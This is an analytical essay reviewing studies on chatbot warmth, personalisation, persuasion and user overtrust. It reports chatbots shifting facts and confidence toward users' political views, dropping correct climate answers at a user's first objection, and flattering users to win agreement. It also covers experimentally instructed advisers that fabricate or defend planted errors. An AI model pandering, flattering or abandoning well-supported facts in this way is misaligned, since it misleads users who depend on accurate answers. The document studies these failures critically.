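Choosing facts that are relevant to the user is helpful and need not favour anyone. A baker has more use for figures on shop burglaries than for a crime total that includes stolen bicycles. But if burglaries fell while assaults rose, answers tailored to each person's job would give her a rosier picture than her neighbour, a nightclub doorman, although both answers would be true.

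A chatbot can argue in her terms and sound friendly without changing any facts, so in themselves these are matters of presentation. Agreeing with her can also change what it reports. Crime in the town fell this year, so the easiest way for the chatbot to keep agreeing with her is to leave out the fall or deny it.

Real chatbots mix all of these. Praising a user's question, for example, is both warm and mildly flattering. To find out how each one affects trust, researchers have to vary it while holding the others constant.

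### The same arguments in different wording

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, varied a chatbot's tone and way of explaining but kept its arguments identical. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to judge a flood-barrier project in a fictional city, which nobody could already know or have opinions about. Participants read an assessment by experts, who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks at the expense of other public services. They said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

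The plain version of the assistant answered in a neutral tone with three bullet points. The warm version added praise, emojis and a greeting such as "Great question". The contextualised version said it would draw on the participant's background, and used analogies and terms from their job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got an assistant that was both warm and contextualised. The researchers never told the assistant what a participant had decided, so it could not adjust its answers to agree with that decision.

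The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth made the drop in participants' confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller, and adding only contextualisation had almost the same effect. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one.

Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant or detectably changed what they decided. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it afterwards.

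The experiment also found that lower trust did not always mean less reliance. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, as it had argued. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge the advice, or followed it without thinking highly of it, but did not test either explanation.

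We can be fairly confident that neither warmth nor contextualisation alone helped the assistant persuade, but less confident that either made it less persuasive. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20, and the two effects it found were about 0.15. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The contextualised answers were also about 21 words longer, and the separate effects were no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for length and readability.

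We also can't credit the assistant with every change of mind, because there was no comparison group that reconsidered the budget without talking to it, and each of its answers ended by encouraging participants to think again. But if people had simply been wavering, more of those who first rejected the budget would probably have switched too.

Other studies that Yazan and colleagues cite suggest that an answer's content matters more than its style. Explanations that used people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks, while people relied less on models that imitated the way their social group speaks. Trust rose when product recommendations matched what users wanted, and when an assistant expressed the same opinions as users. If this pattern holds, personalisation raises trust by making answers more relevant to users or closer to their opinions, and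 both changes can also alter the facts users read. The pattern would also fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that people consider agreeable chatbots unbiased.

### Whether people would trade accuracy for a pleasant chatbot

People might also put up with mistakes because they enjoy a chatbot's company. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, surveyed 173 Americans who used ChatGPT and Google to look things up. It compared 113 people who used both every day with 60 who used only Google every day. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5.

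| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| The same, because it is human-like | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| The same, because it is conversational | 3.48 | 2.68 |

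Daily ChatGPT users leaned towards accepting some incorrect information in exchange for ease, human-likeness or conversation, and the others leaned against it. The researchers conclude that people may give up some accuracy for more personalised interactions. Both groups did name personalised responses as their main reason for preferring ChatGPT to Google, but the statements about incorrect information didn't mention personalisation.

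The statements are also ambiguous. Someone who agrees that they would prefer ChatGPT "despite incorrect or misleading information" may be willing to accept more errors, or may only mean that they like ChatGPT and know it makes some. The statements don't specify how many errors or on what subject, and a person might accept an error rate in a film quiz that they would refuse for drug doses.

A survey of stated preferences can't show what people do when they have to give something up to get accuracy. It also can't measure overtrust, because that requires comparing people's trust with how often the answers they received were right. The link between human-likeness and trust could have more than one explanation. Seeing ChatGPT as human-like may make people trust it, or people who trust it may use it more and come to see it as human-like. An experiment could answer more of these questions by offering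 people a friendly chatbot and a plain one with known error rates, then recording which they chose when a mistake would cost them money.

### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

Personal data might help a chatbot persuade someone by showing which argument is likely to suit them, even if analogies and emojis don't help. Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether it does.

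Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to choose arguments that would persuade the participant.

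GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent without it in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the data, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than humans, and having the data did not make humans measurably more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. To personalise the conversations, the researchers gave the model the user's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included personal data, or used a separate model to select the replies most likely to persuade that user. On average, these methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none of them ever added more than 1 point.

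| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |
| Conversation | Timed debate, with the participant defending an assigned side | Open discussion, nine minutes on average |
| Personal data | Six demographic and political facts | Opinion and reasons, plus nine demographic and political facts in some versions |
| Personalised AI compared with human opponents | 81% higher odds of greater agreement | Not tested |
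| Personalised AI compared with the same AI without personal data | 49% higher odds, not significant | 0.43 points more persuasion, significant |

Both results can be right, because the 64.4% figure compares GPT-4 with people and so combines the effect of having personal data with the effect of being GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported that this difference was also significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim in September after finding a calculation error.

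The corrected odds are equivalent to the personalised version winning about 60% of the unequal pairs, with a margin of error from 49% to 69%. The true benefit could therefore be large, tiny or nonexistent. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small benefit and had enough participants to measure it precisely.

The benefit may also really have been larger in the debates. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence and made the choice of argument more important. In the British conversations, even a model without personal data could respond to what users said over several turns, so much of what a profile would have added may have come out anyway. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

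Salvi and colleagues found a clear advantage for personalised GPT-4 over humans on topics where people's opinions were weak or moderate. On topics where opinions were strong, the estimated advantage was still 64% higher odds, but it was no longer significant. Each group of topics had only a third of the debates, so this result doesn't show that personalisation fails against strong opinions.

In other experiments, too, it has been hard to separate the effect of personalisation from the model's general ability to persuade. According to Yazan and colleagues, Hause Lin and others ran three political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group that received unpersonalised answers, and the difference was not significant.

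In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, information increased persuasion much more than personalisation did. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This 2.3-point gain was about five times the average gain from personalisation. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

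The models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation when it focused on information, compared with about two otherwise.

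The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the argument persuaded people. In one test, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than a model given the ordinary information strategy. This offers users little reassurance, because the false claims came mixed with true ones in support of the same argument.

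### When warmth and agreement change the facts

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade. Ordinary chatbots usually have no such instructions, but they may still change what they report to suit the user.

Making a chatbot's tone warmer may also change the content of its answers. In the flood-barrier experiment, the researchers added warmth through instructions and supplied the arguments themselves, so the content couldn't change. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher instead trained models to be warm, in a study published in Nature in 2026. Yazan and colleagues cite it as showing that such training can make models less accurate and more sycophantic, even when it targets only surface cues.

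Training a model to be friendly can change the claims it makes, plausibly because training adjusts the same internal numbers that determine what the model states. Friendly people also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns from friendly text may pick up this habit along with the tone. Such changes in claims are compatible with the other experiment, in which friendly phrases didn't make arguments more convincing, because that experiment kept the arguments fixed.

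Personal details can affect the content of a chatbot's answers without any special training. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers varied with the politics the statements implied. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users, which agrees with what Törnberg and Schimmel found using surveys.

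*AI Pandering* (2026) describes a similar test with whole conversations, in which language models played users with various political outlooks and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although none of the simulated users stated their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of the conversations, most strongly for users with extreme views. They adopted the user's framing, recommended different news sources to different sides and sometimes encouraged users to act on their views.

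On immigration, some of this is a change of emphasis. A user who worries about public services and one who worries about labour shortages can both get accurate answers that focus on their own concern. But the chatbots also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Suppose a chatbot tells one parent that vaccines do not cause autism and tells another that this is probably true but still debated. The second answer says nothing false about vaccines, but it misreports the state of the evidence, so the difference in confidence amounts to a factual error.

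Simulated users may be more consistent in their politics than real ones, which could exaggerate the shift. The chatbots also had few clues about the users' politics, since the users never named a party or an ideology. A real chatbot with months of stored conversations would have many more.

The campaign group Global Witness used invented users to test what chatbots recommend on climate change. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that Grok gave climate denial content to a user who seemed to be anti-science. But a month before these results appeared, Grok had given the standard scientific answer in Manny Rayner's test, which prompted it to focus on evidence. The same chatbot could apparently answer correctly in one setting and promote climate change deniers in another.

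Other chatbots adapted less. According to Radio Free (2025), Meta AI gave both invented users similar recommendations, which included climate activists and official climate bodies. ChatGPT shared misleading claims and recommended climate sceptics, but it attached a warning to those recommendations. Global Witness argued that a chatbot can give people personalised, relevant information without endorsing false claims. Meta AI's answers suggest that developers can achieve this at least some of the time.

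Users can also push a chatbot away from the facts by objecting to its answers. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some agreed with false claims, such as that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

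*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. For example, if a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and loses 33, it loses about 26 of those at the first objection and the other 7 under heavier pressure.

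The early reversals are the most worrying, because few users fabricate evidence but many will say they don't think an answer is right. How a model should respond is less clear. A chatbot that never changed its answer would be useless when the user was correct, and tests that challenge only correct answers can't show whether models give way more readily to mistaken users than to well-informed ones. But "I don't think that's right" on its own contains no evidence, so it gives a model no good reason to abandon a well-established fact.

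People who doubt the climate science are the most likely to get these false answers, because they are the most likely to object to the correct one. Those who already accept the science have no reason to object, so they keep the correct answer, and a high average accuracy can completely hide the difference between the two groups. The reversal may also make doubters more confident, since they seem to have won an argument with a source that first disagreed with them.

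### Two people, one chatbot

Answers may therefore differ more between two users of the same chatbot than between users of two different chatbots. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that a search engine ranks sources of medical information that anyone can look at, whereas a chatbot merges them into one account and may adapt it to the user. Omissions from that account are harder to inspect than the order of a results page.

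In Törnberg and Schimmel's test of political opinions, answers varied more with the user's politics than with the choice of chatbot. When the user changed from a conservative Republican to a progressive Democrat, the share of answers closer to those of Democrats changed by at least 42 percentage points for each of the six models. When the same kind of user asked, that share differed by at most 29 points between models. The test used multiple-choice opinion questions and users who announced their politics, and did not measure facts in ordinary answers.

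The comparison is rougher for facts. On textbook-style climate questions, the best models in the UNESCO report answered between 88% and 96% correctly, a range of 8 points. Models lost 31 to 35 points under pressure, about four times as much. A user who argues with a good chatbot could therefore end up much further from the facts than one who switches to a slightly worse chatbot and accepts its first answer. Language also made more difference than the choice among the best models, with average accuracy at 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. However, the range between chatbots would be wider if it included the weaker ones, and the report measured these differences in separate tests.

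The choice of chatbot can matter more for questions about recent news. For example, Grok 4 did far better than GPT-5 on the questions into which Suzgun and colleagues had put a false detail. Two people who hold similar views, ask neutral questions and don't argue will probably get similar answers from the same chatbot.

A direct test would have several kinds of user ask several chatbots the same factual questions, then compare how much the answers vary between users with how much they vary between chatbots. *AI Pandering* comes closest, because it tested both ChatGPT and Grok with a range of political personas. However, its main findings are about how far the chatbots adapted to their users, not whether those differences were larger than the gap between the two chatbots. The claim is well supported for stated political positions, but for facts it is still a reasonable guess.

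If it is right, asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. Two chatbots with access to the same person's history may agree because both have adapted to that person. Turning off memory removes one source of this agreement, but the user's wording can still reveal their politics, and ChatGPT's answers lean politically even when it knows nothing about the user.

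## When users rely on chatbots more than accuracy warrants

Fluent, confident and friendly answers can raise trust, but the extra trust does harm only when it leads people to accept answers they should have rejected. To show this, researchers need to know how often the same users accept correct answers as well as wrong ones, because even a sensible user of a very accurate chatbot will accept a few errors. A simple measure of overtrust is therefore the share of correct answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept.

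A user who accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one has a gap of 100 points. A user who accepts both equally often has a gap of zero, because her decisions don't depend on whether the answer is right. Someone who rejects everything also has a gap of zero, though she trusts too little. So a small gap is a sign of overtrust only if people accept many of the wrong answers.

### Health advice from a colleague and from an official

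*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) measured how closely trust in a chatbot matched its accuracy, which the paper calls calibrated trust, among 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women, known as ASHAs, advise families on vaccination, pregnancy and childcare, often with limited training and no quick way to reach a supervisor. In August 2024, the researchers showed each worker four mock-ups of a WhatsApp chat in which a chatbot answered a health question. About half of the answers were wrong. For each one, the researchers asked the worker whether she would follow the advice.

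On routine questions, such as when a baby should get the tuberculosis vaccine, the workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but would still have acted on more than half of the bad advice.

Each answer came from one of four personas, which gave the same medical content in different voices.

| Persona | Correct answers followed (routine) | Wrong answers followed (routine) | Gap (routine) | Gap (harder questions) |
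|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral robot | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26 | 32 |
| Reports what most local health workers do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 30 | −9 |
| Friendly colleague who tells stories about other workers | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15 | −6 |
| Health department citing its guidelines | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81 | 82 |

On routine questions, the workers followed the friendly persona's wrong answers 15.0 points more often than its correct ones. With the official persona, they followed correct answers 81.4 points more often than wrong ones, which is close to ideal.

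These percentages come from very few answers. The workers followed 18 of the friendly persona's 20 wrong answers and 9 of its 12 correct ones, so the negative gap is no evidence that friendliness makes people prefer bad advice. But they followed only one of the official persona's 11 wrong answers, and the difference between the two personas' wrong answers is too large to attribute to chance. The overall gap of 26.0 points also depends on the mix of personas. Without the official one, it would be about 12 points.

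In the harder questions, official advice clashes with local realities. In one, a mother wants to give birth in hospital but her family objects. The workers followed all of the friendly persona's wrong answers to these questions. Wadhwa and colleagues report identical statistical test results for the routine and the harder questions, so the results probably come from a single analysis rather than two independent ones.

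The workers also preferred using the friendly persona in 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the official one in only 11. A developer who chose the more popular of the two would therefore get the one whose mistakes the workers were least likely to catch.

In interviews, workers said that the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew, while friendly confirmation got "a quick yes". This may be right, but another possible explanation is that the personas didn't give quite the same information, and the official one's errors were easier to spot. A trained worker can recognise that "The guidelines say you should stop persuading the family" is false, but "A colleague at your health centre stopped persuading the family" may well be true, even if the colleague was wrong to stop. If so, an official tone would protect people much less on a subject in which they have no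 training, and could even make a false claim more convincing.

Wadhwa et al. also point out that these workers are usually right to trust colleagues, who know which advice families will accept. A chatbot that imitates a colleague gets the same trust, but it lacks a colleague's experience and doesn't have to answer for the result.

### When it makes sense to accept everything

The gap doesn't account for how often a system is right or how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user accepts all its answers. Her gap is zero, but whether she trusts it too much depends on how much harm a wrong answer to her questions could do.

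If a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong, a user who trusts it completely and asks 100 trivia questions will believe five wrong answers. Checking each answer might take two minutes, or 40 minutes for each error she catches, and few people would think that worth the trouble. If a nurse asks for 100 drug doses instead, checking still takes 40 minutes per error, but without it five patients may get the wrong dose. Even after 20 doses, the chance of at least one error is 64% if the errors are independent.

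If one answer in 20 is wrong and a check always catches the error, checking is worthwhile when the harm from a mistake outweighs the effort of 20 checks. At 99% accuracy, the harm would have to outweigh the effort of 100 checks. Accepting every answer unchecked can therefore be reasonable for some questions and reckless for others, even with the same user and chatbot.

### Advisers that are always wrong

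The health workers didn't find out which answers were wrong until the session was over. If they had found out during the session, they might have learned which persona to doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning in four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against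 the participant's answer.

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
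| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Figures are safer to compare within a row than between experiments, because the last question differed. In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about that question. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to talk them out of a right answer.

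Experiment 3 is the strongest test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it. With feedback, 67% of students followed an adviser that had been right four times, and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 38% followed the accurate adviser and 48% followed the inaccurate one. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it shows only that students had not learned to avoid the bad adviser, not that they preferred it.

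The 67% is also worrying. Once people learn that a source is reliable, its next mistake is more likely to mislead them. These students had been about 95% sure of a correct answer, and most of them gave it up because an adviser with a good record argued for the wrong one.

Students without feedback recognised some bad advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its arguments for right answers and 48% of its arguments for wrong ones. But students who had four conversations with an adviser that was wrong were no more sceptical of it in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

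Other students in Experiment 3 saw only a message giving the AI's answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had been right and 6% followed one that had been wrong, so people can learn which source to believe without talking to it. Conversation mainly made the adviser more persuasive. Across all versions of the experiment, 42% of students gave in after a conversation and 17% after a message alone.

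Jones and colleagues instructed the unhelpful advisers to argue for their assigned answer as persuasively as they could and allowed them to make things up. A normal chatbot that gets a fact wrong might back down more easily when a user objects, and no popular chatbot is wrong every time. The students also got no reward for accuracy.

However, an ordinary chatbot gives its users fewer mistakes to learn from. Four mistakes in a row are hard to miss, but if a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who asks it five questions has a 77% chance of getting five right answers. In that case, even with perfect feedback, she would learn only that the chatbot is reliable, and might not learn which kinds of question it gets wrong.

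### AI advisers, human advisers and flattery

In Experiment 4, the advisers were either OpenAI's GPT-5 or other participants. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI had more influence from the first conversation, when 83% of people gave in to an AI that disagreed with them and 50% gave in to a human who did.

This result doesn't show that people generally prefer machines to human advisers. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, although 94% of those who had talked to the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were members of the public who often knew little about the question and had to defend an answer that the researchers had chosen for them. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared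 with 59% for the AI. Someone who knew the subject well, such as a physics teacher, might have done much better.

In the last conversation, participants accepted 78% of the AI's arguments for right answers and 63% of its arguments for wrong ones, a gap of 15 points. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%, a gap of 32 points. People were apparently better at telling when a human adviser was wrong than when the AI was, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Human advisers were least convincing when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves, and an AI adviser may not have that difficulty.

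Jones and colleagues then had a language model label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. When participants had first disagreed with the AI, the odds that it would win them over were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them. Flattery might be a result of agreement, though, if the AI praised participants for coming round to its view. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran another analysis that used only the AI's first message and took into account how the participant had opened the conversation. In that analysis, flattery was the only tactic linked to winning participants over, with odds about 2.5 times as high.

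This still doesn't prove that flattery persuades, because it wasn't randomly assigned. Flattery also can't be the main reason AI advisers succeed, because people followed GPT-5's advice most of the time even though it flattered them in only 8% of conversations. The older GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations.

Students who said they knew more physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were not clearly harder to talk out of their answers. Students who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were slightly more resistant.

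### Whether checking helps

Unlike the students in these experiments, most chatbot users can look things up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer to each and a button that opened a web search. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other source, including other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

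Most people checked the chatbot's answers either every time or not at all, with 82 visiting ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. They checked wrong answers about as often as correct ones. A warm tone didn't noticeably change how often they checked, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers.

People who visited more web pages were no more accurate. This is not very surprising, because the researchers chose questions on which search results conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading results. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, in India, but the chatbot sometimes named the mosquito, and a quick search could easily seem to confirm that answer. Searching would probably work better for checking a date or a price. The experiment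 also had no group without web access, so it shows that people can still rely on wrong answers after checking them, but it doesn't measure how much checking reduces that reliance.

Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. But individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who turn to several AI tools may be better at this kind of task, so the finding only weakly supports using one chatbot to check another.

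Asking the same chatbot again is an even poorer check, yet people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to do this and less likely to look elsewhere. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed a similar habit in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors for three tasks, including summarising an article and planning a trip to Copenhagen, and instructed it to defend the errors if anyone questioned them. Some of the people who relied on the chatbot most hesitated over an answer, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted what it told them.

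Others who relied heavily on the chatbot copied whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute during the trip planning. People who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully first, form their own idea of the answer and edit what they pasted. Liu and colleagues picked these small groups out of a large number of recorded sequences, so the patterns are better treated as leads for further research than as reliable warning signs. It is also unclear whether reading the task first prevents overreliance or whether careful people both read the task first and avoid relying too much on the chatbot.

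### Do people who trust chatbots check them less?

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) questions whether people who trust a source more check it less. In a survey of 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots every day, 36.6% agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, and 67.3% said they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the two was 0.01, where −1 would mean that checking always falls as trust rises and 0 means no linear relationship. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the answers but always checked them. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which careful writers do even when they expect few mistakes.

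The survey is good evidence against a strong link between trust and checking among these users but can't rule out a weak one. It measured each with one question. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation changed to −0.12, which is still compatible with no link but is in the expected direction.

Browser records from Yazan and colleagues' study suggest the opposite, since people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary web pages. Records of what people did are better evidence than their own estimates, but this study measured trust after the task, when people who had checked the answers had discovered that several were wrong. Checking may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust making them check.

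Both accounts may be partly right. People could have a fairly fixed habit of checking or not checking answers, which depends on how much they trust chatbots and how careful they usually are. If so, asking them to trust chatbots less would change their behaviour less than a designer might hope, and making checks quicker might change it more.

### The case against a general diagnosis

These experiments show that people can rely on chatbots too much, but not that most people do so most of the time. One reason is that the researchers deliberately included many wrong answers. The health workers followed 84.7% of correct answers to routine questions and 58.7% of wrong ones, which looks careless when about half the answers are wrong. If they followed correct and wrong answers at the same rates with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, then out of 100 answers they would follow about 3 of the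 5 wrong ones and reject 14 or 15 of the 95 correct ones. They would make about five times as many mistakes by trusting too little as by trusting too much.

This calculation assumes that their behaviour would stay the same, and it counts all mistakes equally. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that following bad advice is worse than rejecting good advice, because it may harm a patient, whereas a worker who rejects good advice falls back on her training and her supervisor. That argument is good when a supervisor is within reach, but weaker in a village without phone coverage, where rejecting a correct warning could delay an urgent referral.

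People can also distrust machines too much. Pyae cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than the human alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people making numerical predictions gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person, which they call algorithm appreciation.

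The timing of mistakes may explain part of this conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm fail. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, reliance started high and also fell once people learned that the adviser had been wrong. So the same person could trust a chatbot too much before its first visible mistake and too little afterwards. But the loss of trust was weak in Experiment 1, where 61% of students still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times.

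In the experiment with web access, Yazan and colleagues found that participants sometimes trusted the chatbot too little, as well as too much. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its wrong answers, but also its correct ones. The effect on correct answers was larger, so these participants were slightly less accurate overall.

Two German experiments about sunscreen offer further evidence that people don't trust chatbots unconditionally. In one, 508 adults read a chatbot's accurate answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Warning them that the chatbot's data came from unknown and possibly poor sources did not change how they judged it. In the other, people trusted a scientist more than a chatbot. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because people tend to think of machines as objective.

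The preference for the scientist is reassuring, but people could trust a scientist more than a chatbot and still trust the chatbot too much. The first experiment couldn't test whether people would reject wrong answers, because the chatbot's answers were accurate. The failed warning is also inconclusive. People may have already known what it told them, or they may have ignored a good reason for caution.

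Surveys of stated trust are also mixed. In Simon's survey, 75% of users trusted AI's answers to factual questions, about twice the share in Pyae's survey. The surveys had different respondents and different questions, and someone may trust the answers they have received without trusting "a chatbot's answers" in general. Neither figure shows overtrust, because the surveys didn't record how often the answers were right.

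### How low trust and high reliance can coexist

Someone can express doubt about chatbots in general in a survey and still follow almost everything a chatbot tells them. When they have to decide what to do with a particular answer, they often don't have a better one.

Suppose a student has no idea which of two answers to a physics question is right, so her own guess has a 50% chance of being correct. She thinks the chatbot's answer has a 60% chance of being correct. In a survey, she might say she doesn't trust it, since she expects it to be wrong 40% of the time. But her best choice is to follow it every time. Her stated trust could fall from 90% to 60% without changing what she does.

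This applies to many of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In the first two experiments, students answered only 49% of the initial questions correctly, about what they would have got by tossing a coin, so it was reasonable at first to follow an adviser who seemed to understand the subject.

Following the advice was no longer reasonable once feedback had shown the adviser to be wrong all four times. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer. The students in Experiment 1 knew something was wrong with the advice. They rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, yet 61% followed it on the last question.

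The students may have misjudged why the adviser had failed. When the researchers asked whether the unhelpful adviser had made honest errors or had been instructed to mislead them, students thought both about equally likely. Someone who blames honest errors can hope that the next answer will be better. The adviser also gave reasons, and a person may find an argument convincing even if they have a low opinion of its source. Before starting, everyone had read a warning that the adviser "may not always be correct", but this did not help them judge a particular argument.

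Convenience can also lead people to rely on a chatbot more than they trust it, as Simon's survey suggested. Someone in a hurry may use a chatbot she considers mediocre because checking its answer would take more time than the question is worth. As in the trivia example, this can be sensible.

Low trust reported in a survey is therefore poor evidence that people are safe from a chatbot's mistakes. To test whether they are, researchers have to give people right and wrong answers and see which ones they act on.

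### Feedback on facts and feedback on framing

Feedback helped people rely less on bad advisers, and users sometimes get feedback on a chatbot's factual claims. If a chatbot tells a resident of the invented town that crime fell by a quarter this year, she can see in the police report that it fell by a tenth. After a few such errors, she may start to doubt the chatbot's figures.

If the chatbot instead tells her that crime fell by 10% this year and leaves out the rise over five years, this year's police report will confirm what she read. That confirmation could even raise her trust in a chatbot that keeps leaving out facts that favor the same side.

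Jones and colleagues also note that political and historical disputes may never have a decisive answer that could serve as feedback. But they used only questions with a right answer, and they say it is unclear whether their results apply to subjects on which people hold strong views. They therefore did not test the idea that feedback corrects trust in facts much better than trust in framing, which is an inference from their experiments.

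In their Experiment 1, 24 students had an adviser that was right in the first four conversations and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. Of these students, 23 accepted the false answer. If a good record can make people accept a false claim, it may also make them accept a one-sided account made up of true claims. That would fit what Lee and See observed about trust in machines.

On the other hand, people may resist slant better than they resist false claims about physics. Participants were hardest to mislead when they were already confident in the right answer, and someone who knows both sides of a dispute well can notice when one is missing. If the resident is asking about crime because she knows little about it, this would not help her. The checks people report making would not help her much either. When Pyae asked which outputs people always verify, the most common responses were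 facts and numbers, and the ones the chatbot gave her are correct.

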